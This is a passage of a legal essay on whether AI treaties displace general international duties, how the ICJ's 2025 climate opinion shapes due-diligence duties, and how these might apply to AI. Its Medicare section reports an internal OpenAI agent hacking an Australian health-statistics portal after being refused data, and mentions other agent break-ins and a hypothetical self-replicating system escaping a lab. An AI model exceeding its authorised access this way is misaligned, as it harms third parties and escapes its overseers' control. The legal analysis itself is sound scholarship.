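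Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported much the same outcome. ABC News reported that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weaker text to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes humanitarian law, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

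The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons would not help supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to force negotiations, because the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia and the United States have both joined that treaty, but neither has made a similar promise about autonomous weapons.

An earlier draft from the same week is more useful for considering a request to the ICJ. According to Løvold, it suggested that the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary". The delegates were trying to write down existing law but disagreed about what it required. The General Assembly could decide by majority vote, without Russian or American consent, to ask the Court to settle that point. But the Court's answer might come too late for the talks, which are due to end by 2028.

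## Whether a specialised treaty displaces general duties

If governments ever adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons or other AI systems, some of its parties will probably argue that it is the only law on the subject. High-emitting states made that argument about the climate treaties. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) rejected it in 2024, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did so in 2025.

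### Two meanings of *lex specialis*

*Lex specialis* is the principle that a more specific rule takes priority over a general rule on the same matter. In paragraph 166 of the climate opinion (UN General Assembly text), the Court explained that the specific rule may either replace the general one or elaborate on it. When it elaborates, the general rule still affects how judges interpret the law.

The Court gave a clear example of replacement in 1980, after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. A state can usually respond to another state's breach by suspending some of its own duties towards that state. But diplomatic law has its own remedies, and a government that suspects diplomats of spying may expel them or break off relations. The Court held that these remedies were enough, so Iran could not justify holding the diplomats by pointing to American misconduct.

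The second meaning appeared in the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. Kiani (2025), in *From ‘Nuclear Weapons’ to ‘Climate Change’*, identifies this as the first case to take *lex specialis* into account. Opponents of the weapons had relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary killing. Other states replied that the covenant does not mention war or weapons and was meant for peacetime.

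In paragraph 25, the Court held that the covenant's right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict, as the *lex specialis*, decides which killings in war are arbitrary. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in a lawful attack has not killed arbitrarily, although the same shot in peacetime would be murder. The covenant barely helped the opponents of nuclear weapons, because it could not forbid a killing in battle that humanitarian law allowed.

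Opponents of autonomous weapons would face the same problem in challenging their use on the battlefield. In peacetime, however, human rights law would directly govern police use of an armed drone that selects its own targets, and it permits lethal force in far fewer situations than the law of armed conflict does.

The Court has since used the term less consistently. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, it said that some rights belong only to humanitarian law, some only to human rights law, and some to both. It again called humanitarian law the *lex specialis*. A year later, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it repeated the three categories but left out the term.

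### The dispute over the climate treaties

Some participants told the Court that it should apply only the climate treaties, which are the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, these participants included the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Germany.

If the climate treaties had displaced customary international law, an injured country would have had much less law to invoke against a large emitter. Under the Paris Agreement, each party sets its own emissions target, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and a state that fails to do so may owe reparation.

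In paragraph 165, the Court began from the principle that judges should, where possible, interpret several rules on one issue as "a single set of compatible obligations". In paragraph 167, it adopted a test from the International Law Commission. Under that test, *lex specialis* applies to two rules on the same subject only if there is an actual inconsistency between them or a discernible intention that one should exclude the other.

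In paragraph 168 the judges found no inconsistency between the treaties and other international law. The preambles of the 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules and principles, so the parties had recognised that the treaties were only part of the solution. In paragraphs 169 and 170 the judges found no intention to exclude other law in the treaties' object and purpose. The fact that states had negotiated the treaties carefully was not enough to show one. The parties knew what other law existed and could have said that they wanted to displace it.

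The Court concludes in paragraph 171 that *lex specialis* "does not lead to a general exclusion" of other rules by the climate treaties. The word "general" leaves room for a state to argue that one provision of the Paris Agreement conflicts with one customary rule and should prevail on that point.

Völkerrechtsblog's *From Harmonization to Coexistence* emphasises that, on this reading, custom and the treaties apply equally to the same subject. This goes further than paragraph 25 of the nuclear opinion, where one body of law supplied the meaning of a term in the other. Shrivastava (2026), in *Rejecting Lex Specialis, Affirming Systemic Integration*, sees the issue as a question of method that underlies the whole opinion. Systemic integration means interpreting a treaty in light of the other law that binds its parties, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires.

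A related argument concerned the consequences of a breach. According to *Towards State Responsibility in the ICJ Climate Change Advisory Opinion?*, the Melanesian Spearhead Group, an organisation of Pacific states, replied that the Paris Agreement's compliance procedure does not displace the general rules on state responsibility because it is cooperative. The Court agreed that those rules apply.

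### ITLOS and the Paris Agreement

ITLOS made a narrower comparison, between the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) and the Paris Agreement. Article 194 of UNCLOS requires states to take all necessary measures against marine pollution, and some participants argued that states meet this duty by keeping their Paris commitments.

In paragraph 223 of its opinion, the Tribunal replied that the two treaties are separate agreements with separate obligations. The Paris Agreement complements UNCLOS but does not supersede it, so a state cannot satisfy Article 194 simply by complying with the Paris Agreement. In paragraph 224 the Tribunal held that the Paris Agreement is not *lex specialis* to UNCLOS. It added that even if the Agreement were *lex specialis*, states would have to apply it without frustrating UNCLOS's goal of protecting the sea.

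That last remark makes displacement very difficult, because almost any weaker obligation could be said to frustrate the goal of a stronger one. But the Tribunal still used the Paris Agreement's temperature goal to help decide which measures are "necessary" under UNCLOS, so it interpreted the older treaty partly in light of the newer, more specific one.

The ICJ combined more bodies of law than ITLOS had. *The ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion and Systemic Integration*, in the Cambridge International Law Journal, notes that the Tribunal made only a cursory reference to human rights law, whereas the Court found that human rights law, environmental treaties and custom "inform each other". This was partly because the Tribunal had confined itself to obligations under UNCLOS.

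### How far treaty compliance proves compliance with custom

After deciding that treaties and custom both apply, the Court considered whether a state that complies with its treaties also meets its customary duties. It said in paragraph 314 that full compliance with the treaties in good faith "suggests" that the state substantially complies with its customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate. But it added, citing paragraph 223 of the ITLOS opinion, that a state does not fulfil those duties simply by complying with the treaties.

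The two statements are consistent if treaty compliance is evidence of compliance with the general duties but not a complete defence. A critic of a government that has kept its climate commitments would have to show what else it should have done. But the Court was referring to the treaties under its own strict interpretation, so a government that sets itself an easy target and meets it can rely little on paragraph 314. The Court also limited its answer to "the present stage", so the same compliance might count for less later.

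Under paragraph 315, states outside the treaties have the same customary duties as other states. They may be able to show that they meet those duties by cooperating as treaty parties do. If they do not cooperate in this way, they have "the full burden of demonstrating" that their policies comply with custom. The United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, is therefore still bound by custom but has lost its easiest way to show compliance.

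In paragraph 307, the Court said that the customary duties to cooperate and to prevent harm provide a standard for deciding whether existing treaties still serve their purpose and whether states must agree on new ones. It said in paragraph 304 that no state has to conclude a treaty, but each must make good faith efforts towards collective action.

Paragraph 315 would probably work less well against states that refuse to join an AI treaty than against states outside the climate treaties. Nearly every state belongs to the climate treaties, so the Court could treat the parties' conduct as general practice. In 1969 it held that a treaty can produce a customary rule quickly only if participation is widespread and includes the states whose interests are specially affected. A red-lines treaty without the United States and China would lack the two states most affected by it.

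### The case for displacement

The high emitters' argument was stronger than the Court's brief answer suggests. A climate treaty is a bargain in which governments trade money, technology, flexibility and emissions cuts. Many accepted the Paris Agreement because they could set their own targets. If judges later find a stricter duty in customary law, those governments have made concessions without getting the flexibility they were promised in return. They may then refuse to negotiate the next treaty, or agree only to vaguer terms.

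These bargains can be very specific, as the one over compensation was. Article 8 of the Paris Agreement deals with loss and damage, the harm from climate change that countries can no longer avoid. Governments adopted the agreement together with a decision stating that Article 8 does not provide a basis for "any liability or compensation". A delegate who had insisted on that wording could reasonably feel cheated when the Court said a state may owe compensation under the general law.

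The reply is that the decision limited what countries could claim under Article 8, and they could have extended that limit to all of international law but did not. Some small island states, including Nauru and Tuvalu, declared that they did not give up any rights under the law of state responsibility by joining the agreement. Therefore, not every party promised to rely on the treaty alone.

The Court's remark that states "could have expressed" an intention to displace other rules is less convincing as an account of how treaties are negotiated. In talks that require consensus, the high emitters could have blocked a clause preserving customary law and the island states could have blocked one excluding it, so silence may have been the compromise. But if silence favours neither side, judges need a default rule. Keeping both obligations is a sensible one, because the opposite rule would let governments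 weaken existing duties by signing a treaty that appeared to strengthen them.

The worry about future treaties, including those on AI, remains. Governments have now seen that general duties survive unless a treaty excludes them, so when they next negotiate limits on something valuable, their lawyers may ask for a written exclusion.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The obvious candidate for a specialised treaty that might displace general duties is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. The convention cannot displace any duties yet because it is not in force. It will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

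Albania became the 21st signatory of the AI convention in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed only one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member of the Council of Europe. The convention needs four more ratifications, and even if all four came in December 2026, it would not enter into force before April 2027. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada have signed it, but China has not.

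The convention also leaves out much of what red lines would cover. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

| Proposed red line | Position under the convention | General law that could still apply |
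|---|---|---|
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Outside, as national defence | UN Charter and humanitarian law |
| Weapons that kill without human control | Outside when used for national defence | Humanitarian law; human rights law |
| Research on self-replicating AI | Outside before release, unless testing could interfere with rights | Any customary duty to prevent harm that extends to AI |
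| Mass surveillance by an intelligence agency | Parties may leave it out | Human rights treaties |
| Social scoring by a public authority | Inside | Human rights treaties |

An exemption from one treaty does not make the exempted conduct lawful. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticises the convention's national security provision as a "blanket exemption", which is a fair complaint about the convention's reach. But parties may use the exemption only on the understanding that they act consistently with international law, including human rights law. According to the explanatory report published with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), international law may still cover AI in national defence.

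The displacement argument would be more serious for uses of AI that the convention covers. Under Article 16(4), each party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether human rights treaties already require states to ban social scoring, a government could reply that states had considered bans and chosen to leave the decision to each party.

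That reply would probably fail both parts of the Court's test. The duties are consistent, because a government can assess whether a ban is necessary and also have a duty to impose one. The text also suggests that the parties did not intend to displace other duties. Article 21 of the Council of Europe's convention provides that nothing in the convention limits human rights or related obligations under a party's own laws or "any other relevant international agreement". Lawyers call this a savings clause because it preserves other law that the treaty might otherwise be read as replacing.

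Article 21 mentions national laws and international agreements but not customary international law. A government might argue that the drafters meant to preserve only the first two. The Court would be unlikely to accept this, since in 2025 it did not treat silence about other rules as enough to exclude them. But mentioning customary law in Article 21 would have prevented the argument.

Article 27(2) gives EU rules priority in dealings between parties that belong to the European Union, as long as those parties respect the convention's object and purpose. The convention has no similar provision about customary international law, which makes it harder to claim that the drafters meant to exclude it.

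If the parties disagree about what the convention means, no court has automatic jurisdiction. Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose, including taking the matter to the Conference of the Parties. The Conference may recommend a non-binding interpretation, which parties are expected to take into account in good faith, according to the explanatory report. Because the Conference is not a UN body, it cannot request an advisory opinion from the ICJ. The General Assembly could request one, but the Court would then be interpreting a treaty that most UN members have not joined.

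### Two clauses for a red-lines treaty

The drafters of a future red-lines treaty could themselves settle whether it displaces general duties. Suppose the treaty bans the release of AI systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but lets governments license research on them in secure laboratories. A laboratory follows every rule in the treaty, but its system escapes and disables hospital computers in a neighbouring country. That country's government says that the laboratory's state broke a customary duty to prevent harm across borders. This example assumes that the duty covers harm from software, which is a separate question.

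A savings clause might read:

> Nothing in this treaty limits or replaces its parties' obligations under customary international law or other treaties. Complying with this treaty does not by itself establish that a party has met those obligations.

With this clause, the licence would not protect the first state from the claim, because the clause's second sentence would stop that state from treating its compliance as a complete answer. The state could still cite its compliance as evidence that it had been careful, and the neighbour would still have to prove a lack of care.

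An exclusion clause would do the opposite:

> This treaty alone determines the parties' obligations to one another regarding the AI systems listed in Annex I. A party that complies with this treaty has no further obligation to another party regarding those systems under any other rule of international law.

This is the discernible intention that the Court looked for in 2025 and did not find. If both countries had joined the treaty and the system was in the annex, the neighbour would have no claim under custom. A country outside the treaty could still bring one, because a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it. The clause also could not override the UN Charter or peremptory norms, which are the few rules that no treaty may set aside, such as the prohibition of genocide.

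If the treaty had neither clause, the Court would probably reach almost the same result as with the savings clause. The two rules do not conflict, because a government can license a laboratory and still take care that nothing escapes. The result could change if the treaty gave each party a *right* to carry out licensed research and custom required that party to stop because the risk was too great. That would be an actual inconsistency, and without a savings clause the specific right might prevail.

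Governments could not use a weak protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to escape their existing obligations under humanitarian law. Article 2 of the convention provides that nothing in it or its protocols detracts from those obligations. The 1949 Geneva Conventions also forbid special agreements that reduce the protection they give to wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians. However, Article 2 does not mention human rights law.

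For other red lines, a savings clause would be useful, but a treaty that says nothing on the point is nearly as good, so sponsors could give up the clause in exchange for a stricter prohibition or for inspections. Dropping a clause they had already proposed carries a risk, because judges can consult the negotiating record when a text is unclear. A government could cite the clause's removal from an early draft as evidence that the parties intended to exclude other law. Sponsors who doubt that they can win the clause may do better not to propose it.

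## How a duty of care is turned into specific obligations

General duties still apply alongside a specialised treaty, but most are vague. The most important one in the 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states and of areas that no state controls, such as the high seas. A government cannot tell from this wording alone whether it has to pass a law, inspect a factory or warn its neighbours. The ICJ worked out what the duty requires for greenhouse gases, mostly in paragraphs 272 to 300. An opinion on AI would have to do the same for a very different danger.

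### From a smelter to the climate

The duty goes back to a dispute over fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, which damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may permit this kind of serious injury to another's territory. In 1949 the ICJ stated a wider principle in the *Corfu Channel* case, after mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. It held that a state must not "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

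The modern wording comes from a 2010 judgment about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment.

In the climate proceedings, some governments argued that this duty covers only direct harm across a border and does not apply to climate change, because climate change is global and cumulative. The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 134 of its opinion, as circulated by the UN General Assembly. It quoted its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, which had extended the duty to areas beyond national control. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor in Toronto, notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that all the Court's judgments on the duty had concerned harm across borders. The Court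 thus relied on a short passage in an earlier advisory opinion to extend the law.

### A standard that needs a duty

The Court held in paragraph 135 that a state's duty to prevent harm is an obligation of conduct, which means the state must act with due diligence but does not have to succeed. The Court took its wording from its 2007 judgment about genocide in Bosnia, in which it said that states must employ all means reasonably available to them.

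Christina Voigt, who represented a conservation organisation in the proceedings, explains in Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) that the Court treated due diligence only as a measure of how well a state performs some other obligation. Similarly, a judge must decide that a driver owed care to the person the car hit before deciding whether the driver took enough care. The Court did not accept the view of several participants that due diligence is a rule of its own, although the General Assembly's request had mentioned "the duty of due diligence".

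The standard is not limited to the environment, as the Court's use of a genocide case shows. But anyone who wants to apply it to AI has to identify the obligation it measures.

The standard is also objective, according to paragraph 300, so a government cannot meet it simply by believing it has done enough. What is reasonable depends on each state's circumstances, but the Court said in paragraph 137 that judges can set a general level of care if they know the overall character of the risk.

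### The elements

*Probability and gravity.* The duty arises once there is a risk of significant harm, even if nothing has happened yet (para. 274). The risk depends on both the probability of the harm and its severity, and a greater risk demands more care (para. 275). A small chance of an enormous disaster could therefore require as much effort as a likely but lesser harm. The Court added that the risk can come from many small contributions, even if nobody can work out each state's share (para. 276).

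*Available science.* Paragraph 283 requires states to look for the scientific information they need to assess a risk, so a government may not avoid the duty by staying ignorant. A state that lacks the capacity to obtain the information or act on it may have an excuse. Under paragraph 286, states are expected to use readily available technology that can deal with the risk, and cost affects how much a court can reasonably expect of them.

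Precaution applies before the science is settled. In paragraph 294, the Court agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that a state falls short of its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

Richer and better organised states must do more, under paragraphs 290 to 292 of the Court's opinion. A state's duties grow as its economy and institutions do, so the Court did not simply divide the world into developed and developing countries. A state cannot use limited means to justify undue delay or a general exemption.

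*Rules and enforcement.* Paragraph 281 requires states to have a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and to be vigilant enough to make it work. Under paragraph 282, the rules must cover private companies as well as public bodies. Some governments had objected that companies, not states, produce most emissions. The Court replied in paragraph 428 that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so nobody needs to prove that the company acted on the state's behalf. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* (Foster, 2025) calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". This duty would matter at least as much for AI, because private companies build most of the leading systems.

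*International standards.* A court may also look at standards that states and experts already recommend. Under paragraph 287, these standards can be non-binding and can include technical norms. This would help with AI, where most international texts are voluntary. A voluntary text would not create a duty, but it could show what a careful government does.

The Court had already required states to assess the impact of industrial projects that might cause significant harm across a border. In paragraph 297 it treated that requirement as part of a more general rule about assessing environmental risks. Each state decides what its assessments contain, but under paragraph 298 the content must suit the project's size and likely effects.

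*Notification.* Under paragraph 299, a state must notify and consult other states in good faith when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and working out how to prevent it requires consultation.

Assessment and notification are the easiest elements to check, because a government either sent a warning or did not. Earlier judgments seemed to treat these procedural steps as separate from the duty to prevent harm, so a state could skip one and still comply with that duty if no harm resulted. Brunnée argues in the Völkerrechtsblog post that the 2025 opinion changes this, and that failing to assess a risk could now breach the duty by itself. That seems right, since in paragraph 289 the Court described both kinds of step as ways of exercising due diligence.

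### What "stringent" means

In its 2024 opinion, ITLOS called the standard of due diligence for greenhouse gas pollution "stringent" because of the high risks. According to Verfassungsblog, the Tribunal set an even stricter standard for pollution that affects another state's environment. It also said that due diligence should not depend largely on a state's discretion. The ICJ adopted the word "stringent" in paragraph 138 and asked for "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention".

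Neither court called the standard stringent for every kind of harm. In paragraph 137, the ICJ called it stringent for climate change because science had indisputably established the risk, which all states contribute to and suffer from. A court considering AI could not say the same about a system escaping human control, because experts disagree about how likely that is. It might still require a lot of care because the possible harm is so grave, but it would have to justify this for each type of risk.

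A strict standard is also more useful when courts can measure states' conduct against an agreed target. The climate treaties set a goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and both courts used it to judge whether states' efforts are adequate. Governments have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI, such as a maximum acceptable probability that a system escapes its developer's control. Without one, a court could require governments to take great care but would struggle to say how much care is enough.

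### Who may complain, and what they must prove

In paragraph 440 the Court found that the duties to protect the climate are *erga omnes* obligations, which each state owes to all states together. Any state may therefore invoke a breach, even if it has suffered no injury. Under paragraph 443, an uninjured state can demand that the responsible state end the breach and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

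Urs (2025), in *Open the Floodgates*, criticises how little reasoning the Court gave for this finding. For the customary duties, it cited only a commentary by the International Law Commission, whose members had disagreed in 2018 about whether the duty to protect the atmosphere has this status. Previously, the Court had allowed uninjured states to sue over common obligations only under particular treaties, such as the Genocide Convention, after interpreting each one. Urs warns that governments may become less willing to accept the Court's jurisdiction over environmental disputes. The finding is easier to defend in principle, since without it there might be nobody to complain about damage to the high seas. But the Court tied it to "global environmental commons", which limits its use elsewhere.

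Causation matters only for some remedies. In paragraph 433 the Court said that a state can be responsible for a breach even if the breach causes no harm. But a state that wants compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. In paragraph 435 the Court rejected some participants' argument that this link is impossible to show for climate change, and others' argument that the Court should presume it.

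In paragraph 437 of its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice divided causation into two steps. A claimant must first show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, such as a drought, and then show how much of the damage comes from a particular state or group of states. Scientists can often settle the first question, but a court would have to decide each state's share from the evidence in the case.

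### Which duty would cover AI?

The simplest objection to using this reasoning for AI is that the Court was interpreting a duty about the environment. That duty would not apply to a model that helps criminals break into a bank, unless the attack also damaged the environment, so a court would need a different main duty.

One possible basis for a duty of care over AI is the broader principle from *Corfu Channel*, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The environmental duty grew out of that case, which was about mines, so the principle was never limited to pollution. But because of the word "knowingly", the duty begins when a government learns of a danger, whereas the climate duty requires it to look for dangers.

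The law on cyber operations shows how much this difference matters. Eric Talbot Jensen, a professor at Brigham Young University, compares that law with the ICJ's climate opinion in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by a group of independent experts, is the main reference work on cyber operations. It recognises only a limited duty of due diligence. The duty applies only if the state knows about the harmful operation and the harm passes a high threshold, and it does not require the state to monitor its networks or prevent attacks in advance.

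Jensen accepts that the climate opinion does not change any of this, but expects some governments to borrow its language. He thinks the consequences would be drastic. States would have to monitor networks and supervise private companies much more closely, which would raise human rights concerns, and countries with little technical capacity might struggle to comply. A duty to notify other states would probably rule out operations such as Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. Jensen also argues that if cyberspace counted as a global commons, any state could claim reparations for a harmful operation. But paragraph 443 of the opinion does not let uninjured states claim reparations for themselves, and calling cyberspace a commons is doubtful, since servers and cables mostly sit on some state's territory.

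His worry about surveillance applies less to AI developers than to the internet as a whole. A government could inspect the few companies that train the most capable models without reading anyone's messages. This is a reason for states to accept a broader duty, but customary law requires evidence that they have already accepted it. Jensen reports no consensus even on how due diligence applies to cyber operations. For now, a court would have stronger support for the narrower principle that a state must act when it knows about a dangerous AI operation on its territory.

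### The argument from the right to life

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, take a different route. Their article, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, concerns the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. It cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The argument has three steps:

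1. Nobody knows the probability of extinction, but experts generally agree that it is above zero.
2. The precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, does not let states use that uncertainty as an excuse to wait when the harm would be irreversible.
3. Human rights law obliges states to take positive steps to protect life, so they must regulate AI to reduce the danger.

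The second step is open to dispute. In paragraph 161 of the climate opinion, the Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and did not call it a separate source of obligations. The paper also accepts that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal meaning. But its argument does not need precaution to create the duty, because the right to life can do so. Precaution would then help determine when the duty begins and how much care it requires.

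The human rights duty fits AI better than the environmental duty does because human rights treaties already protect people against many kinds of danger. A common objection is that a state owes these duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction. This is a serious problem if an American system harms people in Australia, but much less so for extinction, which would also kill everyone in the country that failed to regulate.

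The argument is weaker on what governments would have to do. A duty to reduce the risk of extinction could support safety tests, licences or a complete halt to development, and experts who disagree about the risk will disagree about which is reasonable. The right to life also has little to do with most AI incidents so far, in which agents have broken into computers without threatening anyone's life.

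### The Australian Medicare breach

One of those incidents offers a practical test. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

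OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs, but did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It told the agency it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed patient records or personal information. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the hack in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay.

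Australia has not brought a claim against the United States, but suppose it did, arguing that the US had failed to exercise due diligence over a company on its territory. Under the climate opinion's method, Australia would have to show the following.

| Element | What Australia would have to show | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | International law obliges the US to prevent private AI systems from harming computers abroad | Weak |
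| Probability and gravity | Before 19 June, there was a foreseeable risk of significant harm | Mixed |
| Available science | US officials ignored evidence that agents might hack without instructions, or failed to look for it | Mixed |
| Capability | The US had the means to supervise companies like OpenAI | Strong |
| Rules and enforcement | US law did not adequately control agents that companies run internally, or officials did not enforce it | Fairly strong |
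| International standards | US oversight fell below recognised norms for testing agents | Weak, as few such norms exist |
| Impact assessment | The US should have required an assessment before companies gave such agents internet access | Mixed |
| Notification | The US failed to warn Australia, or should have made OpenAI do so promptly | Weak on the warning, better on the reporting rule |
| Precaution | The US disregarded plausible signs of danger | Mixed |
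| Causation, for compensation | Proper US rules would have prevented Australia's loss | Weak |

Australia's best argument is about regulation. The agent was internal, so rules that apply only when a company releases a product would not have covered it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recounts that the Trump administration revoked a 2023 executive order on AI and that California's governor vetoed a bill on extreme risks in 2024. California later passed a narrower law on transparency and incident reporting. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds that gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

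The US could reply that its legal system was already responding. Ordinary laws against hacking and negligence apply to AI companies, though lawyers dispute how well those laws fit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI over that attack in November. These steps concern a different incident and came after the Medicare breach, but they make it harder to say that American officials did nothing.

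Timing is also a problem for Australia, because a court would judge the US by what it knew or should have known on 19 June. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026) lists several cases in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These would be powerful evidence of a pattern, but the Hugging Face attack happened in July, and the press did not report until September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring. Australia would have to rely on earlier warnings, or argue that the US should have required companies to report such incidents. A reporting rule would also have addressed the 83-day delay, which was OpenAI's and not the government's.

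The small amount of harm is another weakness. Albanese called the direct effects minor (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). Australia could answer that the duty concerns the *risk* of significant harm, and that an agent able to break into this portal might have reached something more sensitive. It would need technical evidence for the second point.

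Causation would be hard to prove, even though the physical facts are simpler than those of climate change, since one agent entered one system and computer logs may show how. The breach of duty would be the US failure to regulate, so Australia would have to link its costs to that failure. In the 2007 Bosnian case, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but awarded no compensation for it, because the judges could not be sure that Serbia would have averted the killings by doing its duty. Australia would likewise have to show that an American inspector or safety rule would have stopped the agent. It could avoid this problem by asking only for a declaration, an apology or better rules.

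Still, the weakest part of Australia's claim is the first step, establishing that the US had a duty to prevent this kind of harm. Without that duty, it does not matter how carelessly the US behaved. The *Corfu Channel* principle might establish one, but nothing suggests that the US government knew about the agent on 19 June.

Australia might instead say that the hack violated its sovereignty. EJIL: Talk! describes two grounds for this under the *Tallinn Manual*: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping its government's functions. Some governments doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule, and lawyers also have to settle whether a violation requires intent. Even if intent is not required, OpenAI is a private company, so Australia would have to connect the agent's conduct to the US government. The argument would be much stronger if a government had been running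 the agent.

### Effort rather than prohibition

If a court did find a suitable duty and applied every element to AI, it could say that governments must supervise developers, require tests before agents get access to the internet, make companies report incidents, and warn other countries about serious dangers. Governments would find these obligations much more useful than a general instruction to be careful. But a state would breach them by making too little effort, and the opinion would not list systems that nobody may build.

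The climate opinion shows how wide the gap between a duty of care and specific obligations can be. The Court accepted 1.5°C as the main temperature goal, and Foster notes that the world cannot stay below it if companies develop new fossil fuel projects. Yet the Court did not prohibit such projects. It said in paragraph 427 that licensing fossil fuel exploration *may* be part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate, and that emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself the wrongful act. Two judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, thought the Court should have been more emphatic about fossil fuels.

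Due diligence is a duty of effort, but it might require a government to forbid a particular AI experiment if no safeguard could make it acceptably safe. In paragraph 447 the Court said that a state in breach may have to revoke the laws or decisions that caused the breach, and these could include a licence. But someone would first have to prove that the experiment was dangerous. A red line is supposed to make such proof unnecessary by banning the whole category in advance. Under a duty of effort, a government that licensed research on self-replicating AI, tested the systems and inspected the laboratories could comply with the law while allowing what the red line would forbid.

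## How courts without a trial establish technical facts

A court cannot say how much care a danger requires without knowing roughly how likely and how serious the danger is. In a lawsuit, two opposing sides supply the facts and challenge each other's evidence, but in advisory proceedings nobody is responsible for doing this. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) left its hardest question about nuclear weapons open partly because it lacked facts. It had little trouble with the facts of climate change in 2025 because governments had spent decades agreeing on the science, which they have only just begun to do for AI.

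### What reaches the judges

The organisation that asks the question supplies the first documents. Article 65 of the ICJ's Statute requires it to send all those likely to help clarify the question. For the climate request, the UN Secretariat sent a dossier in the summer of 2023 and added to it that October, according to the opinion that the UN General Assembly circulated.

Governments and international organisations then file statements, and may comment on one another's. In the climate proceedings they filed 91 statements and more than 60 sets of comments. These comments are the nearest equivalent to a rebuttal, but states do not always file them. In the nuclear proceedings before the International Court of Justice, only Egypt, Nauru and Solomon Islands commented on others' statements, and Nauru later withdrew its comments.

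Papers from non-governmental organisations remain outside the case file, but in the climate proceedings the Court put them on a web portal for participants, who could cite them like any other publication.

At the hearings, each delegation chooses its own speakers. In 1995 Japan brought the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Marshall Islands brought Lijon Eknilang, a council member from Rongelap, an atoll contaminated by fallout from an American nuclear test. No opposing lawyer cross-examined them. The judges may ask questions, and four did so at the end of the climate hearings. In response, 67 participants replied in writing.

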